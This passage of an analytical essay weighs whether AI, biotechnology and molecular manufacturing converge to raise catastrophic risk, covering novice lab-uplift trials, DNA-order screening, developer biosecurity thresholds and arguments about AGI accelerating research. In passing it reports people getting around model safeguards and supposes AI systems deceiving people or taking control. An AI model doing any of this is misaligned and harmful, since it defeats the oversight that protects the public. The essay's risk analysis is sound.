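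*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on bare silicon, where the same kind of molecule was much less reliable. It added carbon in 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead, so the researchers could plan only about five steps in a row. They then shortened the molecule's legs and replaced a germanium atom in it with carbon. The new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts. This is a large improvement, but a molecule with a failure rate of nearly 2% could still produce 163 successes in a row.

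These results show that a machine can form chosen bonds by mechanical positioning in a vacuum, which Smalley doubted. He may still be right that few reactions are reliable, because the company has demonstrated only a handful. *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, which describes the career of one of the company's principal scientists, presents the 2026 experiments as settling the question of feasibility. The experiments settle it for single steps but not for a factory. Each molecule delivers one pair of atoms before the researchers must move to a fresh one, and nothing they have built can make another tool.

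The paper by Blue and colleagues has 58 authors, and *Mechanosynthesis*, a newsletter article, points out that they include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who have worked on such tools for more than two decades. Work that needs so many specialists is very far from the weapon that Joy feared, which would need only knowledge. In 2000 he thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but it has not come. Molecular manufacturing therefore gives little support to the claim that convergence is putting mass destruction within reach of small groups, though a government or company that succeeded in developing it could still start an arms race.

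### Mirror life

Nobody has made mirror life either, but scientists have better grounds for thinking it possible. Cara (2026) explains in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists already make some mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down.

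Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses that attack bacteria. A mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of the usual molecules, might escape both and spread through people, animals and plants. It would be unable to digest many ordinary nutrients, so it might grow slowly or not survive, but it might be able to use those that have no left- or right-handed form. The danger is uncertain because nobody can safely make the organism to test it.

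In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror cells in *Science*. Some of them had previously hoped to create such cells. The group thought that doing so would take at least another decade and a great deal of money. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* likewise describes the field as in its infancy. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that almost everyone now agrees with its title.

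The argument for catastrophe applies differently to mirror life than to molecular manufacturing. There is little doubt that a working mirror bacterium could copy itself, because ordinary bacteria do. But making one still takes so much skill and money that few groups could do it, and persuading those few to stop may be enough for now. The scientists also responded to Szilard's dilemma by publishing, the opposite of what Szilard did. Secrecy would have hidden little, since other biologists could have worked out the danger from textbook knowledge, and publishing let every laboratory know what to avoid.

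Cara reports that some scientists want to ban this research or restrict it heavily, but it is difficult to decide how far the restrictions should go. A ban on mirror bacteria would still allow mirror drugs, but some of the tools that would make those drugs cheaper would also help researchers build a mirror cell. Ireland finds that prevention is proving harder than the wide agreement would suggest, and biologists will have to decide how much useful research they are willing to give up.

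## AI and biological weapons: the best-studied dangerous combination

Researchers can measure whether AI makes biological work easier for people without training in biology, whereas nobody can run an experiment on mirror bacteria or self-copying machines. The combination of AI and biology is therefore the best available test of the claim that convergence puts destructive power within reach of more people.

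AI could help an attacker in two ways. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude explain, plan and correct mistakes, which is most useful to people who lack expertise. Specialised models, trained on large collections of proteins or genomes, propose molecules that do not exist in nature. Until recently, only people who already knew a lot of biology could make much use of these specialised models.

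### Knowledge and laboratory work

Some steps towards a biological weapon are informational, such as understanding published research, planning, and working out why an experiment failed. Others are practical, such as obtaining materials and equipment, handling living cells, and producing and delivering the agent. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) cites a 2025 RAND report which concluded that turning AI's knowledge into a weapon would still take specialised expertise and laboratory work.

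An attacker has to succeed at both kinds of step, so the chances multiply. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a group has a 10% chance of getting the informational steps right and a 5% chance of then managing the practical ones. Its overall chance is 0.5%. An AI model that raised the 10% to 80% would raise the overall chance to 4%, even if it didn't improve anyone's laboratory skills. If the practical chance were one in a million, the same help would hardly matter. The danger therefore depends on how hard the practical steps are and whether AI helps with them too.

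### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals and a well-equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the models ran without their usual safety filters.

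The tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| All three core tasks, predicted by outside forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
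| All three core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so AI made no significant difference. There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

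The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. Because so few people completed the core tasks, it would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing them. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would also have to do. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that current AI could do.

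In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The respondents overestimated how well novices would do both with and without AI, as the table shows. As the weeks passed, novices who had AI found it less helpful, while those without it became surer that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

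### Why the novices failed

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get from practice and can't easily put into words. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another by reading the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces, which they could do entirely on a computer, before assembling them. The trial counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method.

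Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%. Bad advice had therefore stopped many people before their laboratory skills mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% may overstate how many of the other participants would have succeeded had they chosen correctly, since people who did choose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, a repeat of the trial with current models could well find a larger effect.

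Some biologists think tacit knowledge was never much of a barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives some support for this, because more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be difficult. But producing the virus and assembling DNA were much harder than expected, and Aum Shinrikyo failed despite having trained scientists. Jia and Rodriguez both work with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, so their two articles are not independent.

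### Larger effects on a computer

AI helps novices far more when the work needs no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people eight sets of difficult problems related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had also answered four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models.

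These numbers also have weaknesses. Ten people did all the written problems, a few of them found some of the questions online, and everyone knew whether they had AI. The difference is still too large for these weaknesses to explain easily. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

The experts' scores also need careful interpretation. One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, as they could at work. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far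 such scores are from an estimate of real danger. The laboratory trial used o3 and other models of the same generation, and despite their high scores, these models did not get novices through the core tasks.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. They can't always tell when a model is wrong or think of the next question to ask. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that a scientist from a neighbouring field could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Such a scientist already has laboratory skills, so the extra knowledge would be more useful to them than to a novice.

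AI may eventually help with the practical steps by controlling laboratory robots. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In one experiment, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot that assembled DNA. The robot did the handling that novices found hard, though people still had to own, supply and maintain it.

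### Models that design molecules and genomes

The most striking result from the specialised route came in September 2025, when Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues described working virus genomes designed by AI. They used a genome model called Evo, which had learned from DNA much as a language model learns from text. They tested about 300 designs based on a small, well-studied virus in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. All 16 infect bacteria and cannot infect people. Doctors might one day use such viruses against antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

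A success rate of about one in 20 is high for a whole genome, but the same method may not work for human viruses. Evo's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. Most human viruses are also more complicated, and nobody can safely test hundreds of designs to see which ones spread. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that biological models still predict the effects of viral mutations poorly. The experts NTI consulted saw the period as one of refinement rather than fundamental change.

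Proposing a harmful molecule is much easier than making one. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a drug-discovery program that normally avoids toxicity proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in less than six hours after they set it to seek toxicity instead. The researchers did not make any of the molecules. The experiment concerned chemical rather than biological weapons, but it showed that a small change can make a useful design tool dangerous.

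The two routes are also starting to merge. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a case in which someone without biological expertise used a general AI agent to undo a safety measure in a specialised model. The need for expertise may therefore be less of a barrier to misusing specialised tools than it was.

### Screening orders for DNA

Most laboratories buy their DNA from companies that make it to order, so ordering is a good point at which to stop an attacker. Many suppliers check who the customer is and compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones. The comparison relies on similarity, but AI design tools can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar, although it might still do the same job.

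Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested this weakness in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through four screening programs, which missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers privately told the developers, who then patched most of the programs. After the patches, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 3% would have been harmful.

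Some gaps in DNA screening do not involve AI. In a test approved by the FBI, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus, without using AI design, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. Better screening software would not help with a supplier that does no screening. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, lists gaps in DNA screening and in US federal rules for risky research among the remaining weaknesses.

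### Why developers restrict biology anyway

Developers have several reasons for strict safeguards even though the laboratory evidence is mixed. Trials take so long that their results always apply to old models. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published it the following February, and companies have released much stronger models since then. The possible harm is also so great that even a small increase in its probability could justify considerable inconvenience.

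Developers also find it difficult to tell harmful requests from useful ones. A Google DeepMind researcher quoted in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) says that information for making a vaccine can also help someone "create a bioweapon". Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several countries probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Those countries already have laboratories and trained staff, so the novices' difficulties don't show how much AI would help these programmes.

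In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. According to Lee, one involved attempts to make a virus spread more easily, and some of the researchers hid the purpose of their work or tried to get around the safeguards. The experiments might have had a scientific purpose, so the cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon, but they suggest that developers should worry about trained scientists as well as beginners.

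The restrictions can also block harmless work. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company later cut the blocks by about 85% because they were stopping so much of this work, though virology and toxicology stayed off limits. Safeguards can also fail for ordinary reasons. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's filters for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

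Other developers have to decide with less evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether Beam helped a novice plan a biological weapon more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. This is a reasonable way to judge what a new release adds, but the trial was too small to give a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. If each new model is compared only with the one before it, the danger could also grow through small increases that each look harmless.

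### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it was somewhat uncertain about this judgement.

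Until August 2026, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" with new weapons; now it must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Two months before the change, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but also that without safeguards it could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. Those two judgments are hard to reconcile under a literal reading of the old wording. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version covers only the replacement of experts and leaves out other ways a model might make new weapons possible.

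In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a trial in which 32 participants used the model on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Of the participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model searched the literature and analysed data well, but it cited irrelevant papers and overestimated how new its ideas were.

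Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that this kind of test would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Each model does slightly better than the last, and Anthropic has not said what score would count as crossing the threshold. Someone might also work around the model's poor judgement after its release, for example by pairing it with an expert who filters its ideas. MCNAIR reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1 and found that it rested mostly on labour-intensive tests, which are hard to repeat for every new model.

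Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but still limits access to it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research have to apply for Mythos, which has looser ones.

### Detection, vaccines and other defences

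Combining AI and biology can also help defenders. Health agencies can sequence all the genetic material in a sample of waste water, and software can pick out a virus that nobody was looking for, much as Claude's agents picked out unusual enzymes. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes that AI is changing how people build such warning systems. But a virus found in waste water is already infecting people, and a warning helps only if someone acts on it.

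AI could also speed up the development of treatments. NTI reports that some AI-designed proteins now bind to their targets about as tightly as antibody drugs do. Faster design would help less with vaccines in an emergency, because testing and manufacturing take much longer than design, as they did for COVID-19. AI would save more time if researchers used it before an outbreak to prepare and test vaccines against whole families of viruses. Simpler defenses, such as good masks and cleaner indoor air, work against most airborne germs, including ones nobody has identified.

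No single defence covers every attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises an analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials may stop someone working alone, but a government can make its own DNA and train its own models, so other countries have to deter it. Vaccines and clean air protect people and also help deter attacks, since a weapon that would kill few people is less worth building.

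### An AI risk, a biology risk or both

The danger is best described as an interaction between AI and biology, so it doesn't belong to either field alone. The world would still face natural pandemics, secret state programmes and suppliers that don't screen their orders if AI didn't exist. Modern biotechnology makes an AI model's advice about viruses much more dangerous because it lets more people act on that advice.

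The evidence partly supports the claim that convergence multiplies risk. AI has made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. For laboratory tasks, the best estimate is a 1.4-fold improvement, with a range that includes no effect. Both figures come from 2025 models, and a later finding that bad advice caused many of the failures suggests the laboratory figure will rise. Nobody has measured how much AI helps trained scientists with malicious aims, who may be more dangerous than novices.

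This partly supports ranking AI highly. An AGI would almost by definition reach CB-2, since it could do the work of rare experts. If anyone could use such a system without safeguards, only the practical steps would still hinder an attacker, and robots might make those easier too. That is a good reason to think AGI would make biological weapons more dangerous, but it doesn't establish that AGI carries more risk than biotechnology, because the same deaths would count towards both.

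AI may be the wrong place to intervene against biological weapons, even though it is the most consequential technology. A filter on one company's model doesn't stop an attacker who uses a rival's model or no AI at all, but a DNA supplier can stop either attacker by refusing a dangerous order. Screening orders can't stop a government that makes its own DNA, but it may be among the cheapest protections available against small groups, which worried Joy most.

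## The argument that AGI would bring the other technologies with it

AI has sped up protein design and may yet help people make dangerous viruses, but both of these uses lie within biology. The broadest case for putting AGI first is that it would speed up every field at once, because every field needs thinking. This argument from generality runs as follows:

1. Every other technology is a product of intelligence.
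2. AGI would supply intelligence that people can copy, run fast and improve.
3. Intelligence is the main limit on the other technologies.
4. So AGI will decide when and how the other technologies arrive.

The conclusion is a strong form of the effect claim, that AGI will change the world more than any other technology. Premise 3 depends on evidence about experiments, equipment and money, while premises 1 and 2 depend more on history and on what people mean by "intelligence".

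### Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, a phrase Bostrom later used. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes the sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) with a condition that shorter versions omit, which is that the machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Good also thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

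Good wrote mainly about machines that design machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of AI, applied the idea to other technologies in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, eds., 2008). He wrote that AI "does not belong to the same graph" as progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy, because an AI could do its own engineering, which even the tallest skyscraper cannot. He also argued that intelligent beings invented guns and money, which some people think are more powerful than intelligence.

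Yudkowsky calculated that an artificial brain could in principle run a million times faster than a human one and do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He then imagined how such a machine might obtain molecular manufacturing. It would work out how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to a company that makes DNA to order, and pay someone to mix the contents of the vials that came back, or trick them into it. The resulting proteins would form a crude machine that could take instructions and build better machines. This might take a week, which for the artificial brain would be more than 19,000 years of thinking time.

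AI can now predict the shapes of many proteins and design new ones, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, but nobody has used proteins to build a molecular factory. This shows that a field can solve a famous problem and still be a long way from the technology expected to follow. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because the machine he imagined was far more capable than AlphaFold.

In 2009 the website Edge asked its contributors what would change everything, and Bostrom chose superintelligence. He wrote that all inventions and theories have passed through the human intellect, and that human brain power is "arguably" the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. Machines could think faster than people, and each copy would start with everything the original knew, whereas new scientists have to spend years learning. He expected a superintelligence to quickly develop molecular manufacturing,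 medical nanotechnology, human enhancement and weapons of all kinds. Much of that list could have come from the American reports on convergence. However, Bostrom gave no evidence that a lack of brain power holds technology back more than a lack of money or materials.

### The growth of AI research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, tried to estimate how much faster the other technologies would come, which Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had not done. They measure AI research effort by how many human researchers, working remotely, it would take to make the same contribution, and they estimate its growth by combining two trends.

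The first trend is that AI models are getting cheaper to run. In late 2022 OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. By early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop that MacAskill and Moorhouse treat as roughly tenfold a year. The computing power available for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 25-fold annual growth in the number of AI workers at the same level of ability.

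Each year, human research effort grows by about 4%, while AI research effort grows 25-fold, or by 2,400%. AI's growth rate is therefore 600 times as high, although the amount of research it does may still be much smaller. If AI now did only a millionth as much research as people, it would catch up in a little over four years at these rates.

The estimate has two weaknesses. Prices can fall because companies accept smaller profits or buy cheaper chips, so the tenfold figure may double-count some of the growth in computing power. More seriously, copying a model doesn't give it new abilities, so if one copy can't plan an experiment, a million copies can't either. The calculation therefore applies only once AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires, which MacAskill and Moorhouse considered fairly likely within 20 years.

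### A century of progress in a decade

Growth of 25-fold a year can't continue indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected the largest training runs to grow by another factor of about 10,000 before shortages of electricity and other resources stopped the growth. They give two scenarios for the ten years after AI research effort matches human research effort.

| Growth over ten years | Conservative | Aggressive |
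|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of AI software | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Total AI research effort | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

Ten times the research effort produces less than ten times the progress, because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Economists often write this as g = cR^λ/A^β, where g is the growth rate of technology, R is research effort, A is the level technology has reached and c is a constant. A λ below 1 represents duplication, and a β above 0 means progress gets harder as technology advances. With a simple model of this kind, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over ten years to produce as much progress in that time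 as a century would at the recent rate.

A rougher calculation shows why the answer is in the hundreds. If λ is 1, technology depends only on the total years researchers have worked. Over a century, a workforce that grows by 4% a year does about 1,260 times as much work as in its first year. To do that much in ten years, a steadily growing workforce would have to almost double every year, ending up about 850 times as large as it began.

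Even the conservative scenario far exceeds this. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and still conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. At one point they describe the conservative scenario as a ten billion-fold increase, but their table gives ten million, which is still 1,000 times the raised requirement.

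That margin protects the result against quite large errors in the growth rates. It gives less protection if extra thinking is a poor substitute for experiments (the question in premise 3), because the allowance for experiments is a guess.

The result is also an average across all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to advance fastest, and drug development and particle physics to lag. They point out that the world could make a century of overall progress in a decade even if medicine made none. That would fulfil their forecast, but AGI would not have brought much of biotechnology with it. The argument from generality requires a stronger result, that progress would be fast in each of the other technologies.

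### New weapons, digital minds and other challenges

The main worry in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is that decisions would not speed up as much as inventions. If the events of the past century had been compressed into the ten years after 1925, physicists would have tested an atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People would not think any faster, so it would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

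MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important of the resulting problems and opportunities "grand challenges". Several are dangers that people already associated with the converging technologies. Cheaper gene synthesis could help more people engineer viruses. Insect-sized drones could carry explosives or poison, and one for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. Molecular manufacturing might produce these weapons and new ones, including mirror bacteria. AGI could also increase the danger from nuclear weapons, which are already 80 years old, because industry might grow enough to produce far larger arsenals if robots could build factories and more robots.

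Other challenges come from AI itself. AI systems with goals of their own might take control from people. A dictator with an army of obedient robots would no longer need loyal soldiers. He or she could also copy AI officials whose values never changed, so the regime might last far longer than any in history. The list also covers claims to resources in space, new competitive pressures, AI's effect on what the public believes, the use of sudden wealth, and unforeseen problems.

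Digital minds, meaning AI systems whose interests might matter morally, are a less familiar problem. Nobody knows what would make a machine conscious, so companies may build vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether they can suffer. Even if scientists found out, people would have to decide what counts as death for a mind that its owner can copy and restore, and how to weigh the interests of a thousand nearly identical copies. Companies would also have reasons to obscure whether their systems have feelings, since customers may want artificial companions that seem to have them, and developers may find it convenient to train their systems to deny having any.

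Many of these challenges could arise without AGI, but later and further apart. They support the effect claim to the extent that AGI would make them come sooner and overlap. The list can't also be evidence that progress will be so fast, because MacAskill and Moorhouse derive much of it by assuming it will be.

### Earlier inventions that every technology depends on

Premise 1 is true, but intelligence isn't the only thing that every modern technology depends on. Nobody could design a microchip or a vaccine without writing. People can copy writing, and they have improved it with alphabets and the printing press. The scientific method is almost as good an example, because teachers can pass it on and researchers keep refining it. Computers are fast, programs are easy to copy, and engineers use computers to design better ones.

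Yet a technology such as writing can be necessary for all later technologies and still have little influence on when they arrive. People in Mesopotamia were writing more than 5,000 years ago, but the steam engine came only in the eighteenth century. The brain is even older, and Yudkowsky notes that it is much the same as it was 10,000 years ago, when nobody could read or smelt metal.

One reply is that a society's collective intelligence matters more than the intelligence of a single brain. Bostrom counts larger populations, peer review, notepads and spreadsheets among the ways to increase collective intelligence. On this view, writing and science sped up technology by making people collectively more intelligent, and AGI would do the same on a larger scale. That is a reasonable reading of history, but it makes the argument harder to test, because intelligence will always appear to be the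 cause if any invention that speeds up other inventions counts as an increase in intelligence.

Yudkowsky gives a better reply, which is that language and science left the brain's structure and speed unchanged, whereas an AI could rewrite the program that does its thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that most inventions raise a researcher's productivity only once. A library makes a chemist more productive, but a second copy adds very little. If AI could do the chemist's whole job, every new data centre would add the work of more chemists.

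This distinguishes AGI from writing and the computer, as long as AI can do the whole job. If a person still had to do a tenth of the work, AI could make that person at most ten times as productive, however many copies were running. It would then be an extremely useful tool, like the computer. AI that does parts of a researcher's job, however well, therefore gives the argument from generality only limited support.

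AGI is itself a product of other technologies, especially chips. Yudkowsky feared that molecular manufacturing might bring about AGI instead of the other way round, because it could produce computers so powerful that someone could build an AI without understanding how it worked. In that case, molecular manufacturing could equally be called the technology that brought the others.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

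Premise 2 treats intelligence as something a machine can have more or less of. *Against the singularity hypothesis* makes this assumption explicit by splitting the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. In the best-known version, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents. If no such quantity exists, it isn't clear what would be accelerating.

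People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which gives psychologists some evidence that intelligence is a single quantity in people. They call the common factor g. Yudkowsky thinks g is the wrong thing to consider, because it measures the small differences between people. He is interested in the much larger difference in intelligence that lets people do things mice can't, such as run a company.

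In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers examined Good's argument in detail and thought it did not depend on treating intelligence as a single quantity. According to *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), he held that machines need only some ability that amplifies itself and tends to go with other abilities people care about. Skill at writing AI software is an obvious candidate, since a system with this skill can help build a more skilled successor.

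This keeps the idea of an explosion plausible, but whether one would bring the other technologies with it now depends on how closely the abilities are linked. They may be much less closely linked in machines than in people, as GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory suggests. An AI that was excellent at improving software might be mediocre at deciding which experiment to run next. It could then transform mathematics and computing years before it did much for nanotechnology.

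### Whether improvement would feed on itself

Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom released neutrons that split on average 1.0006 more atoms, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. With an average of 0.9994, it would have died out. If each improvement to an AI leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, a single improvement produces about 1,700 in total before progress stops. At 1.0006, the improvements keep multiplying until something else limits them.

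Nobody knows whether AI that improves AI would keep progress accelerating. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, note that better AI is better at AI research, which speeds progress, but that the easiest improvements come first, which slows it. Chalmers thought the most promising objection to Good's argument was that a more intelligent system might not be proportionally better at designing its successor. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated the size of the returns to self-improvement as an open question. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that AI research on AI software would sustain accelerating progress.

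The history of chips offers limited evidence about whether an intelligence explosion could happen. The OECD cites a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip had grown nearly twentyfold over half a century. Such growth would tend to slow an intelligence explosion, but research effort doubled only a little more than four times while transistor counts doubled about 25 times. If research effort had grown in step with transistor counts, progress would have accelerated sharply. The figures don't show whether a chip with twice as many transistors can do twice as much research, and it probably can't.

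The argument from generality doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, however. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, research effort grows ten million-fold even though AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Their version relies mostly on copying and speed, where Good's relied on self-improvement, so it is less dramatic and easier to defend.

### Enhanced people and emulated brains

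Even if Premise 2 is true of AGI, it might be true of other things too. Bostrom thought people should vigorously pursue other routes to greater intelligence, including better nutrition, drugs that improve memory, genetic selection, and bringing more of the world's population into productive work. Any of these could help every field of research, so they pass the test of generality.

They do much worse on copying and speed. A child born after genetic selection would need more than 20 years to become a researcher, and nobody could copy the result. The size of the population limits recruitment. The world has about ten million researchers, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, so the 600-fold increase in their model would require six billion researchers. Yudkowsky agreed that more intelligent people would help with other technologies and with making AI safe, but doubted that enhancing people would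 necessarily be easier or safer than building safe AI from the start.

Whole brain emulation is a closer rival. Researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to reproduce its workings in software, which they could then copy and run faster. In 2009 Bostrom thought brain-based approaches were more certain to succeed eventually, because the brain already shows that general intelligence is possible, though he allowed that another approach might succeed sooner. Yudkowsky and colleagues saw a possible safety advantage, since researchers could choose to emulate people whose motives they knew.

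Emulation is well behind so far, because neuroscientists are a long way from mapping a whole human brain, and even a complete map of the connections wouldn't show how each cell behaves. If emulation arrived first, the argument would still hold almost unchanged. An emulated researcher would be software that could do a researcher's intellectual work, which meets the broad definition of AGI, and Bostrom places emulation at one end of the range of ways to build it. But much of the credit would then belong to microscopy and neuroscience, and AGI would have come out of the convergence that the American reports described.

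## Whether intelligence is what holds the other technologies back

Premise 3 of the argument from generality, that intelligence is the main limit on the other technologies, is the easiest to doubt. Cells take days to grow however intelligent the researcher is, and a drug company may have to follow patients for years. Critics say that experiments, factories, clinical trials and regulation set the pace of most technology and would slow an AGI almost as much as they slow people.

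### The speed-up formula

Suppose thinking takes up a fraction *a* of a project's time, and everything else takes up the remaining 1 − *a*. If AI makes the thinking *s* times faster and changes nothing else, the whole project goes 1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*) times faster. This is Amdahl's law, named after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 applied the same reasoning to computers with many processors.

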